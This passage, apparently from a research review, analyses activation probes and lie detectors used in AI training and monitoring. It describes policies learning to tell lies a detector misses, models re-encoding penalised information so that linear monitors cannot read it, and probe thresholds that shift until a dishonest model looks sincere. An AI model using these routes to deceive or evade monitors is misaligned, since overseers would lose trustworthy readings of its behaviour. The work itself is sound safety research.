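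Yeung and Ramaswamy report only one run from each starting model, on one task and with one algorithm. They found an equally accurate probe in a 1.5-billion-parameter model (AUROC 0.974), but did not use it as a reward or repeat the steering test on that model. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and they did not test whether a stronger one, or a probe fitted on solutions rewritten in a neutral style, would have prevented the collapse.

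Training on a probe's score can also improve the real outcome while the policy exploits a correlate. Prasad and colleagues' probe rewards did reduce hallucination. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a probe to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write coding puzzles that a 3-billion-parameter solver would get right in one to three of eight attempts. A frozen copy supplied the activations, and invalid puzzles received a fixed penalty whatever their probe score. Tests with the solver on new puzzles showed that the share in this difficulty range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%.

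Optimising against a single probe also made the generator's tasks collapse onto one topic. To reduce this, Wolf and colleagues scored each task with several probes and used the lowest score as the reward, which kept most of the improvement. Their KL coefficient for the coding puzzles was 50 times Yeung and Ramaswamy's. The two studies also used different tasks and validity checks, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

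### Lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave ran a larger experiment and kept the encoding fixed by applying the lie detector to the original model's activations throughout. The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a convincing lie to the truth, while expensive ones recognise lies and reject them. The company uses the detector to choose which answers the expensive raters check, so an undetected lie earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1.

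Cundy and Gleave count an answer as a lie if it contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, the prompt includes a log entry about an app recommending unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and answering "no" counts as a lie.

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying gets a higher average reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. With a detector that catches 57%, the average reward for a lie is 0.29, so telling the truth looks like a much better choice. Yet the GRPO policy that Cundy and Gleave trained with such a detector lied in 93% of its answers on a sample of 100 prompts.

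The calculation fails because a policy does not have to tell average lies. Suppose a detector catches 70% of lies overall, but some kinds much more often than others:

| Kind of lie | Share of the lies in the data | Detection rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 75% | 90% | −0.7 |
| Inconspicuous | 25% | 10% | 1.7 |
| All lies | 100% | 70% | −0.1 |

A policy that tells only inconspicuous lies earns an average reward of 1.7, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The detector still catches 70% of the lies in the original data, but only 10% of this policy's lies. Lying earns more than telling the truth as long as the policy can find a kind of lie that the detector catches less than a third of the time.

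If the penalty for a detected lie were 10 instead of 1, even the inconspicuous lies would earn 0.8, less than the truth. But as with the hidden hack, no penalty reduces the reward for a lie the detector never catches.

To score well this way, the policy has to find lies that the detector misses. GRPO lets it try eight answers to each question, while DPO's single fixed pair gives it little information about why one lie passed and another didn't. This would explain why GRPO policies lied so much more than DPO policies when the detector was weak. As the detector got worse, lying increased gradually under DPO but jumped under GRPO once the detection rate fell below about 70 to 75%.

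GRPO could make the model more honest when the detector was accurate. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers on a sample of 100 prompts. After GRPO with a detector that caught 95% of lies, it lied in 8% of its answers on a similar sample of the same size.

The accuracy a detector needs depends partly on the reward model. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of on comparisons between answers, to imitate a more capable one. With this model, the policies became honest only when the detection rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% in the matching test with the ordinary reward model. A detector that is accurate enough for one training setup may therefore fail in another where the detector's errors are learned faster.

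Accurate detectors probably work for reasons beyond the rarity of undetected lies. Using the second reward model, Cundy and Gleave compared detectors that caught 70% and 88% of lies. At the higher detection rate, the policy's rate of lying fell from about 90% to 25%, but the reward model's success at recognising undetected lies fell only from about 55% to 35%.

The KL penalty also affected how the lies read. With the weakest penalties, the policy's answers all followed nearly the same template, which a person would notice after reading a few. At the default coefficient of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, but policies trained with weaker detectors still lied most of the time, so odd-looking text is not a reliable warning sign.

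The detector had learned more than surface wording. On one test question, it gave false answers a probability above 0.999 of being lies, even when Cundy and Gleave translated them into Russian or rewrote them as verse. But it gave only 0.07 to a false answer they wrote by hand in the vocabulary of honest answers. Some evasive or only partly true answers from a GRPO policy also scored very low.

The main limits of Cundy and Gleave's study are its artificial raters and single dataset. The raters follow a fixed formula, and the scores don't measure whether an honest answer is helpful. GPT-4o judged which answers were lies and agreed with people 91% of the time. Results showed no clear trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The detector was slightly more accurate with larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion, but they did not train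 a policy at the largest size.

Nearly all the lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used in training. Many still scored well above the honest answers in the dataset, so the policy had not learned to make its lies look just like honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms.

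## Training that changes how information is encoded

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read a fixed copy of the model, so their policies could lower its scores only by telling different lies. When a probe reads the model being trained, the activations can change too, and the model may keep using information that the probe no longer detects. The information can move to a new direction in activation space (re-encoding), survive in a form that no linear probe can read, or disappear from the layer that the probe reads.

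Fel and colleagues found all three in an image classifier, where they are easier to isolate than in an agent, and worked out the theory of the first two in toy networks. In the image task, Waterbirds, the model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images, so a model could classify them all correctly from the background alone. The test images showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, the vision model DINOv2 reached only 51.6% on the main measure, worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

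The background resembles cheating by a coding agent because training rewards the model for using it, the designers don't want the model to use it, and a probe can detect the background. The probe was a difference-of-means direction computed from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

### How blocked information grows back

The theory considers stopping a model from using a feature by simply deleting the direction that carries it. An extremely strong penalty with gradients through a linear probe has much the same effect, because it stops the activations from varying along the probe's direction.

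Suppose each input has a core feature c, such as the shape of the bird, and an unwanted feature x, such as the background. An encoder combines them into an activation

z = c·p + x·q

where p and q are vectors of trainable weights. A fixed projection P deletes the part of z that lies along one direction, here the direction in which q pointed at the start. The output layer, with trainable weights w, reads the rest:

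output = w · Pz

Let e be the output minus the target, and let the loss be ½e². If q changes by a small amount dq, the output changes by x(w · P dq). This equals x(Pw · dq), because P is symmetric. Multiplying by e and averaging over the examples gives the gradient, and training with step size η moves q the opposite way:

change in q = −η · E[e·x] · Pw

Just after the deletion, neither factor is zero. The average E[e·x] measures whether the error still varies with x. It is zero in a well-trained model, but the deletion removes the x term from the output, so the error now varies with x. The vector Pw is the part of the output weights that remains after the projection. It cannot be zero because the output depends on c through it.

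The new encoding grows along Pw because the output already depends on that direction and no other. It starts growing at the first step, since neither factor depends on how much of x already reaches the output. The old encoding doesn't change because it lies along the deleted direction, where P makes the gradient zero.

For example, let c and x be independent, each +1 or −1, and let the target be c + x. The model starts with p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1), so its output equals the target. Deleting the second coordinate gives Pw = (1, 0) and leaves an output of c. The error is e = −x, so E[e·x] = −1. With a step size of 0.1, one step changes q from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), and the output becomes c + 0.1x. Training continues until the output is c + x again.

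By then c and x share the first coordinate, which is proportional to c + x. The original probe read the second coordinate, so after the projection it always gives the same score. A refitted probe, trained on labelled activations from the trained model, can read the first coordinate. Its AUROC for x is 0.875 rather than 1 because that coordinate has the same value when c = 1 and x = −1 as when c = −1 and x = 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where activations contain a feature along some direction, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover it. In the example, x is linearly represented but only partly linearly accessible.

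Sharing a direction also makes a second deletion more damaging. If the researcher deletes q's direction after training, the output's weight on c falls from 1 to about 0.17. A similar overlap developed in Waterbirds when Fel and colleagues recomputed a linear eraser at every training step. The cosine between the background and bird directions, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older type of vision network.

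The derivation extends to residual networks, such as language models, in which each block adds its output to a running total. Every block before the deletion receives the same pressure to rebuild x, but only the last has output weights with a frozen part. Attention can also bring x in from another token.

How much a short training run restores a model's reliance on x depends on whether other features can substitute for x. In a simplified linear model where the core features explain 90% of the variance in x, training first recovers most of the lost performance, and only later does the model return to using x. If training stops between these phases, about 2% of the loss caused by the deletion remains, and the model's reliance on x is at 53% of its old level. If the core features were unrelated to x, reliance would be back to about 86% by the time the loss was equally low.

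### Re-encoding in Waterbirds

In the image classifier, Fel and colleagues used a penalty instead of a deletion. The penalty grew with how much the class score changed when the activation moved along the background direction. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the actual background direction rotated away from it during training. Without a penalty, the background direction barely moved. Language models trained through a probe show similar rotations.

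The fixed penalty still had some effect, because worst-group accuracy rose while the direction was rotating. Recomputing the direction often enough worked better. In ten runs with a related penalty, recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%. When updates were 5,000 steps apart, the model's use of the background grew back after each one.

Privacy engineers have run into the same problem. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, trained a network to transmit images without revealing attributes such as gender. They point out that an encoder that keeps training can learn to encode private information in ways a fixed eraser doesn't remove, so they refitted the eraser every five epochs. On photographs of faces, an attacker then guessed the gender correctly 54.8%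 of the time. But the attacker was only 2.1 percentage points more accurate against an encoder with no protection, so there was little leakage to remove, and the result is weak evidence of how well refitting works.

A refitted probe can also succeed where the original fails even when training hasn't re-encoded the information. If the deleted direction came from a fitted classifier instead of a difference of means, the information may still be readable along other directions. In one of Fel and colleagues' toy networks, deleting a fitted linear probe's direction left x perfectly readable by a new linear probe, before any further training. In tests on language models, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that deleting a probe's direction could affect behaviour without erasing the information. To attribute a new direction to further training, a researcher therefore needs to know what a refitted probe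 could read before that training.

### A code that no linear probe can read

Refitting a linear probe finds information that has moved to a new direction, but information does not have to lie along a direction. For example, suppose c and x are again +1 or −1, and the activation is (c, cx).

| c | x | Activation (c, cx) | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
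| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The activation averages (0, 0) for both values of x, so the difference of means is zero. Any linear score also has the same average for both values, and its AUROC for x is exactly 0.5. But multiplying the two coordinates gives c·cx = c²x = x. The information is in how the coordinates vary together, because they have the same sign when x is 1 and opposite signs when x is −1.

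A linear output layer has the same limitation as a linear probe. If the target is c + x, an output of c has an average squared error of 1. Adding the second coordinate, cx, with weight k raises the error to 1 + k², because cx is uncorrelated with x. The code therefore doesn't help the model reduce its error unless a later layer decodes it first.

A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can do the decoding. For an activation (a, b), the expression

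½(|a + b| − |a − b|)

equals x in every row of the table. In the second row, for instance, a and b are both −1, which gives ½(2 − 0) = 1. Two ReLU units are enough for each absolute value, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). Once the layer has written the result to a direction of its own, a linear output can use it. A linear probe placed before this layer would find nothing, although the model's behaviour depended on x.

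### Frequent refitting and the nonlinear code

Fel and colleagues tested whether training would produce such a code in a small network with one ReLU block before the projection and one after it. During 6,000 steps of further training, they periodically recomputed the projection to delete the current direction of x. They then measured how well probes could predict x, using R², the share of the variation in x that a probe's predictions explain.

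When the projection was refitted every 20, 50 or 100 steps, the model rebuilt a linear code between refits, and a linear probe predicted x with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe's R² was at most 0.014, while a nonlinear probe's reached 0.99.

Accuracy just after a new deletion shows whether the model still depended on the linear code. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with x and 0.652 without it. With slow refits, a new deletion reduced accuracy to about 0.50, no better than guessing, because it also removed part of the core features. With frequent refits, accuracy stayed at 0.80, so the model was still using nearly all the information in x even though a linear probe could recover almost none of it.

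The linear code grows faster than the nonlinear one because the output already depends on the direction in which it forms. The nonlinear code needs an early block that writes it strongly and a later block that decodes it, and neither block improves the output much without the other. But a linear projection doesn't remove the nonlinear code, which keeps growing while each refit removes the linear one.

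The sweep over refitting intervals used a single random seed, and the boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not a general rule. In five runs of a similar network with refits every 20 steps, x at first returned in linear form, but after 600 to 800 steps every run had switched to the nonlinear code. The linear probe's R² just before a refit fell from at least 0.89 to between 0.12 and 0.27, while a nonlinear probe recovered x with an R² of 0.95 to 0.96. A monitor that passes a check early in training could therefore fail later under the same procedure.

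Removing the block after the projection confirmed that the model needs a decoder. With a linear output and refits every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe still recovered x with an R² of 0.93, but the model's accuracy fell to 0.50.

A nonlinear probe's success does not prove that training created the code. After Fel and colleagues deleted the linear direction in an untrained network, a nonlinear probe could already recover x with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95, because any ReLU layer that mixes c and x produces something like their product. In the five runs, training roughly tripled the code's share of the activation, from 8–9% to 27–29%, and the later block learned to use it. The evidence for this dependence is the model's accuracy after a new deletion, not the probe's success.

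### The nonlinear code at layer 9

The closest match in Waterbirds came from an eraser at layer 9 of DINOv2. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the eraser, which removes all covariance between the activations and a chosen property while changing the activations as little as possible. Here the property is the background, so the average activation becomes the same for land and water. Fel and colleagues applied the eraser while training all the model's weights, then tested how well different probes could read the background from the activations just after it.

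| Probe at layer 9 | AUROC for the background |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probes, original and refitted | above 0.98 |

The activations for the two backgrounds had equal averages but still spread out in different directions, as in the four-row example. Both linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. A developer who checked only layer 9 with linear probes would have concluded that the background was nearly gone.

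The linear probes' AUROC was not exactly 0.5 because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still help rank two groups that have the same average. Suppose four water images score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four land images all score 0. Both groups average 0, but the water image scores higher in 12 of the 16 water-land pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Small differences between the test data and the data used to fit the eraser can also move the AUROC away from 0.5.

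Later layers can make erased information linearly readable again even when the model has never trained against the eraser. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes a test on a model with fixed weights. Erasing a measure of an object's spatial extent after the first block reduced a refitted linear probe's R² from 0.903 to about zero. Within one attention step, the measure was nearly as readable as without the erasure. The model may have recomputed it from other information or formed a different representation of it. The recovery in DINOv2 therefore may not have been learned in response to the eraser.

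The layer-9 result is therefore good evidence that information can survive a linear eraser, but weaker evidence that training moved it into a new code. Fel and colleagues also say that the result does not identify the toy network's exact product code. Penalising the model's use of the background at the same layer, instead of erasing the background, avoided the problem. The original probe kept an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.0, and worst-group accuracy reached 85.9% to 93.8%, depending on the penalty.

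### Information that leaves the layer

Some penalties gave the model an incentive to stop encoding the background. One of them, Gradient × Input, multiplies the class score's sensitivity to the background direction by how far the activation extends along that direction, then squares the result. Training can bring the penalty to zero by making either factor zero. If the sensitivity is zero, the model still encodes the background but doesn't use it, and if the extent is zero, the model no longer encodes the background along that direction.

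At DINOv2's last layer, training with this penalty made the average activations for land and water backgrounds nearly coincide within each class of bird. A penalty on the sensitivity alone moved the averages but left them separate. Fel and colleagues concluded that the first penalty had erased the background information, because both the original probe and a refitted nonlinear probe failed. Treating the extent as a constant in backpropagation removes the incentive to erase it. When they let a growing share of the gradient through, the original probe worked until that share reached a critical point and then abruptly failed, and a stronger penalty lowered the critical point.

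The penalty did not always erase the background information completely. In another set of three DINOv2 runs with the same penalty, the original probe fell to near chance, but refitted linear and nonlinear probes both declined only from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe was never more than 0.02 better than the linear one, so there was little sign of a hidden nonlinear code. In ResNet-50, a refitted linear probe could read the background throughout. Whether information moves or disappears therefore depends on the network as well as the penalty.

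In Waterbirds, erasing the background at the last layer also prevents the model from using it, because the output depends only on that layer. But a coding agent that special-cases a test needs to know the expected answer, and it may not need to represent that using the answer this way is cheating. If that representation doesn't help earn reward, then E[e·x] is zero for it and the task creates no pressure to rebuild it. A penalty could then erase what the probe reads and leave the cheating intact, and refitting the probe would not help. Waterbirds cannot test this possibility, because the probe there reads the same feature that the shortcut uses.

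### Other possible encodings

Fel and colleagues do not claim that these three cases are exhaustive. A model could also spread information over several layers or tokens, or combine it with more than one core feature. If c, d and x are each +1 or −1, the activation (c, d, cdx) has the same averages and covariances for both values of x. A probe that only compares pairs of coordinates would fail, although the product of all three still equals x. Which probes would work therefore depends on how the model encodes the information. Fel and colleagues' list of five monitoring levels, ordered by how much of the original probe each keeps, covers only some of the possibilities. Models trained adversarially can also defeat some activation monitors.

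## Probe readings that shift under ordinary reinforcement learning

In the Waterbirds experiments, the penalties and erasers acted on the direction that the probe read. A reward that doesn't depend on the probe can also make its readings misleading. Bottman and Oblomkov found this in their 3-billion-parameter logic model, which was rewarded for some false verdicts. As the model learned to give these verdicts, the scores of a probe fitted before training shifted towards them too.

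### A reward for an unchecked claim

Each problem consists of facts, rules and a goal. In a small example, the facts are p1 and p2. Under the rules, p1 and p2 together give p3, p3 gives p4, and p6 gives p5. The goal, p4, can be derived. If p6 replaces p3 in the second rule, p4 can no longer be derived, because nothing gives p6. Bottman and Oblomkov built larger problems in pairs like this, so the two versions have the same facts, number of rules and length.

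The model answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a justified list of everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or list and assigns the reward.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | b = 0.6 |
| "Underivable" with a valid list | r, which varies between runs |
| "Underivable" with an invalid list | 0 |

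The 0.6 for an unproved claim is a deliberate flaw. It imitates a problem in code review, where a test can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. Answering "correct" will therefore sometimes be rewarded when the claim is false.

On an underivable problem, the false answer "derivable" always earns b. The honest answer earns r only if the list is valid, which happens with probability p, so it earns p·r on average. In its simple form, Bottman and Oblomkov's condition is that honesty survives when

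p·r / b > 1

Before reinforcement learning, p was 0.77. With r = 0.466, an honest answer earns 0.36 on average and a false one earns 0.6, so in a group that contains both, training favours the false answers on average.

### When honesty collapses

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model at several values of r. In a control, an honest verdict earned r with 77% probability, whether or not its list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the policy gained nothing by writing better lists. A run "survived" if the model was honest on at least 60% of underivable problems at the end, and "collapsed" if it was honest on at most 20%.

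| p·r/b | Average reward for honesty | Checked lists | Random payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 1 of 1 collapsed | no run |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 1 of 1 collapsed | no run |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 2 of 2 collapsed | 1 of 1 collapsed |
| 0.93 | 0.56 | 1 survived, 1 ended at 35% | 1 of 1 collapsed |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 4 of 4 survived | 4 of 4 collapsed |
| 1.07 | 0.64 | 2 of 2 survived | 1 of 1 survived |

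Some checked runs that started at a ratio just below 1 survived because the model became better at writing valid lists. At a starting ratio of 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which pushed the ratio above 1 before honest answers could disappear. Under random reward, p stayed near its starting value while honest answers were common.

Just above 1, honesty dipped and then recovered. At 1.07, it fell from 99% to as low as 84% before returning to about 95%. The dip was caused by the derivable problems, where the policy learns to stop answering "underivable". This change carries over to problems where that answer is right. The full condition therefore has an extra term on the right-hand side, which fades as the policy settles on the derivable problems.

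The simple condition also held on other tasks. Bottman and Oblomkov tested two coding models, with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could decline to answer school maths problems. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. But a very large reward for the honest verdict, at a ratio of 3, led both coding models to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

### What the original probe reads after a collapse

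The probe results come only from the logic task. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to tell derivable from underivable problems. It read layer 27 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. A score above 0 meant "derivable", and the probe was 99% accurate on held-out problems. They then applied the probe unchanged to the trained models. The table shows a selection of runs.

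| Run | Honest on underivable problems | Original probe: accuracy at old threshold | Original probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, checked | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
| 0.95, random payment | 1% | 72.5% | 0.987 | 97.9% |
| 0.93, checked | 35% | 87.1% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| 0.95, checked | 68% | 91.2% | 0.998 | 97.9% |
| 1.07, checked | 94% | 95.8% | 1.000 | 98.8% |

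In all ten collapsed runs, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its old threshold, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, and the model now also answered as if such problems were derivable.

Both results can hold because, in the collapsed runs, the average scores for derivable and underivable problems were still far apart but both above 0. Underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, and derivable ones between +22 and +27. In the runs that ended honest, underivable problems averaged between −18 and −9.

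Suppose a developer's dashboard uses this probe to detect insincere answers by flagging any answer that disagrees with the probe's reading. Before training, the dashboard would usually flag a false answer of "derivable", because the probe would give the problem a negative score. After a collapse, the same problem might score +8, so the reading would agree with the false answer and the dashboard would show the model as sincere.

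The dashboard would flag only about 2% of the false answers in the worst run, rising to about 45% in the mildest, which a developer would probably notice. A threshold of 17 would lie between the two group averages in every collapsed run, but the developer would need some problems with known answers to find out that the threshold had to change.

### The truth or the planned answer

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth and are bluffing. The surviving ranking partly supports the first claim. These models answered "derivable" to nearly every problem of either kind, so a probe that read only the final verdict could not have ranked the problems. The activations must still contain information about derivability that the answers don't show. Training may have preserved this information because valid proofs still earned more reward than unproved claims.

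However, the probe may be measuring how strongly the model leans towards a verdict. The model begins each answer with its verdict, so it is about to choose one at the token the probe reads. The model was also almost always honest when the probe was fitted, so its planned answer nearly always matched the truth.

In a simplified example, the probe score measures only how strongly the model leans towards answering "derivable". Before training, underivable problems score −15 and derivable ones +15. If training adds 20 to every score, they become +5 and +35. The model now answers "derivable" every time and the old threshold fails, but the AUROC is still 1 because derivable problems still score higher than underivable ones. The AUROC can therefore stay at 1 even if the model has no separate representation of whether a problem is derivable.

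Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements make such a shift plausible. Before reinforcement learning, an update on a derivable problem moved the verdict on underivable problems about as much as an update on another underivable problem did. They liken this to a shift in a single bias shared by both kinds of problem.

The run that ended at 35% honesty is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the model's verdict changes exactly where the probe's score crosses 0. In that run, the original probe classified 87.1% of the held-out problems correctly. Even if all its errors were on underivable problems, it classified about 74% of those correctly, roughly twice the share that the model answered honestly. But layers after the 27th could add a further bias towards "derivable", so the probe could still be measuring a tendency that those layers then override.

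A better test would change the question so that the truth and the expected answer differ, as Jayabahu did with allies and rivals. If the model had to give the opposite verdict on purpose, a score that tracked the planned answer would reverse, while one that tracked the truth would stay the same. Reading earlier tokens could also help, since Bottman and Oblomkov read only one position.

The ranking survived, so training did not erase the distinction between the two kinds of problem. The word "bluffing" suggests that the model holds a belief separate from its planned answer and that this belief plays a part in the false claim, but the ranking doesn't show either.

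### Directions that rotate

In these runs, the original direction still ranked the problems well, but reinforcement learning can also rotate the direction that separates two groups. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe degraded substantially when gradients passed through its score, although a direction can also rotate without them. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a public version that a third party had trained further with GRPO on school maths. Nabi ran 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions through both models and computed the difference-of-means direction between the two groups at each of the 28 layers.

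The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 and fell to 0.17 in the middle layers. Yet a refitted probe separated the groups perfectly in both models (AUROC 1.00).

The original probe might still work on the trained model despite the cosine of 0.45, but Nabi did not test this. Along the old direction, the gap between the new group averages is 0.45 times its full size. Assuming the noise is the same in every direction, a full gap of 10 standard deviations becomes 4.5 along the old direction, which gives an AUROC above 0.999. A full gap of 2 becomes 0.9, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74, compared with 0.92 along the new direction. Much of the old direction survived, since two unrelated directions in the model's 1,024-dimensional activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

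The result is also weak evidence about reasoning or honesty. The probes may have detected vocabulary, since a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.99. The rotation may also be part of a general change, because the activations changed considerably overall and Nabi did not measure how far unrelated directions rotated. At the last layer, the cosine between the two models' activations for the same prompt averaged only 0.49.

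Refitting a probe after a model update usually restores the performance it lost. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retraining the probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 cases. Ordinary training can even make a property easier to read, as it did with correctness in Yeung and Ramaswamy's 0.5-billion-parameter model. But a refitted probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the probe already in use still works.

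### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can similarly make behaviour diverge from probe readings. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a question-answering dataset, after which it invented answers to unanswerable questions more often. A probe fitted before the fine-tuning to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions still had a high AUROC on the fine-tuned model.

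Shi and colleagues conclude that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge and had only become worse at expressing them. They also found that honesty recovered substantially after 60 training updates on examples that included "I don't know" answers. In another experiment, they reset about 20% of the model's parameters to their earlier values, with a small correction. The model's F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions rose from 52% to 73%, averaged over five benchmarks.

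The quick recovery fits their conclusion, but the new examples also taught the desired answers directly. Resetting the weights shows that changing them contributed to the problem, but the same weights could affect both recognition and expression. The probe might also detect something odd about an unanswerable question without measuring what the model knows. Shi and colleagues report AUROC, not performance at a fixed threshold, so their probe could have had the same threshold failure as Bottman and Oblomkov's.

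### How far thresholds move in other models

Reinforcement learning does not always cause a large threshold shift. Shire and Kim tested several public updates, including successive training stages of two open models, OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Tulu 3 (8 billion). The last stage of each was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. With the harmful-prompt probe and its threshold fixed, this stage multiplied the false-alarm rate by 1.06 in OLMo 2 and by 0.91 in Tulu 3, and barely changed the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught.

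One possible reason is that this training had little to do with harmful prompts, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov's reward changed the answers that their probe could predict. Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fit this explanation. After 100 training steps on general instructions, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.4 times its target, compared with 10.5 times after 100 steps on safety data.

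Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning and a different probe, so they cannot establish what caused the shift in the logic task. A direct test would train the same model separately on two rewards, only one of which changes the behaviour the probe was fitted to predict, and compare the probe's scores at equal distances from the starting policy.

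## Whether the measured internal state drives the behaviour

A shifted threshold or a change in how the model encodes the state makes a probe misread the trained model. But a probe can also measure the internal state correctly and still predict behaviour poorly, because that state doesn't control what the agent does. Training can then change the agent's actions without making the state or the probe's reading of it look any worse.

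For example, suppose a coding model's activations each hold two numbers, a and b. The model special-cases the tests whenever b is above zero, and its output doesn't depend on a. Before training, the activation is (−5, −0.5) for honest programs and (5, 0.5) for cheating ones. The probe uses the difference of means, (10, 1), so its score is 10a + b, with a threshold of zero.

| Case | a | b | Probe score | Behaviour |
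|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, before training | −5 | −0.5 | −50.5 | Honest |
| Problem 2, before training | 5 | 0.5 | 50.5, flag | Cheats |
| Problem 1, after training | −5 | 0.5 | −49.5 | Cheats |

Before training, the probe separates the two groups perfectly. Training then raises b on problem 1 because cheating earns more reward. It puts no direct pressure on a, which doesn't affect the output. The model now cheats, but the probe's score rises by only 1 and stays far below the threshold because the probe gives most of its weight to a. Both numbers still have the same meanings and directions as before.

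### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Networks often encode properties that their task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small sentence models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Yet a probe read tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same type of model trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses gave 82.9%.

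Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of model on the full task, the tense probe's accuracy was 82.5% with those vectors and 61.4% with random ones. An agent similarly starts reinforcement learning with everything it encoded in earlier training, whether or not the reward depends on it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which properties BERT, an early language model, uses. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. For each property, they fitted a linear probe, deleted the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated both steps until a new linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

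| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

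The probe identified the starts of phrases well, but removing that information didn't reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, so BERT apparently didn't use it at this point. Parts of speech mattered much more. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 directions in the activations, and removing random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much.

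Even a clear null result applies only to the layer and task tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

Other probes do find information that the model uses. Belinkov reviews an experiment in which researchers used a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

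### How to test for use

A test of use starts with a direction v from a probe and changes the activations along it while the model runs. Adding the direction is called steering. The researcher replaces each activation z with

z + α · v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and α is the size of the push. To remove the direction instead, the researcher subtracts the part of z that lies along it:

z − (v·z / ‖v‖²) · v

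The researcher changes an activation, lets the model continue from it, and compares its behaviour with that of the unchanged model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a successful reading combined with steering is a stronger test than either alone.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that, when added, reliably changed the language in which several models wrote. Removing it affected the language in some settings but did not erase it completely. Adding the direction was therefore enough to change the behaviour, but the models probably also carried information about the language elsewhere.

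Almost any large change to the activations will affect the output, so the test needs controls:

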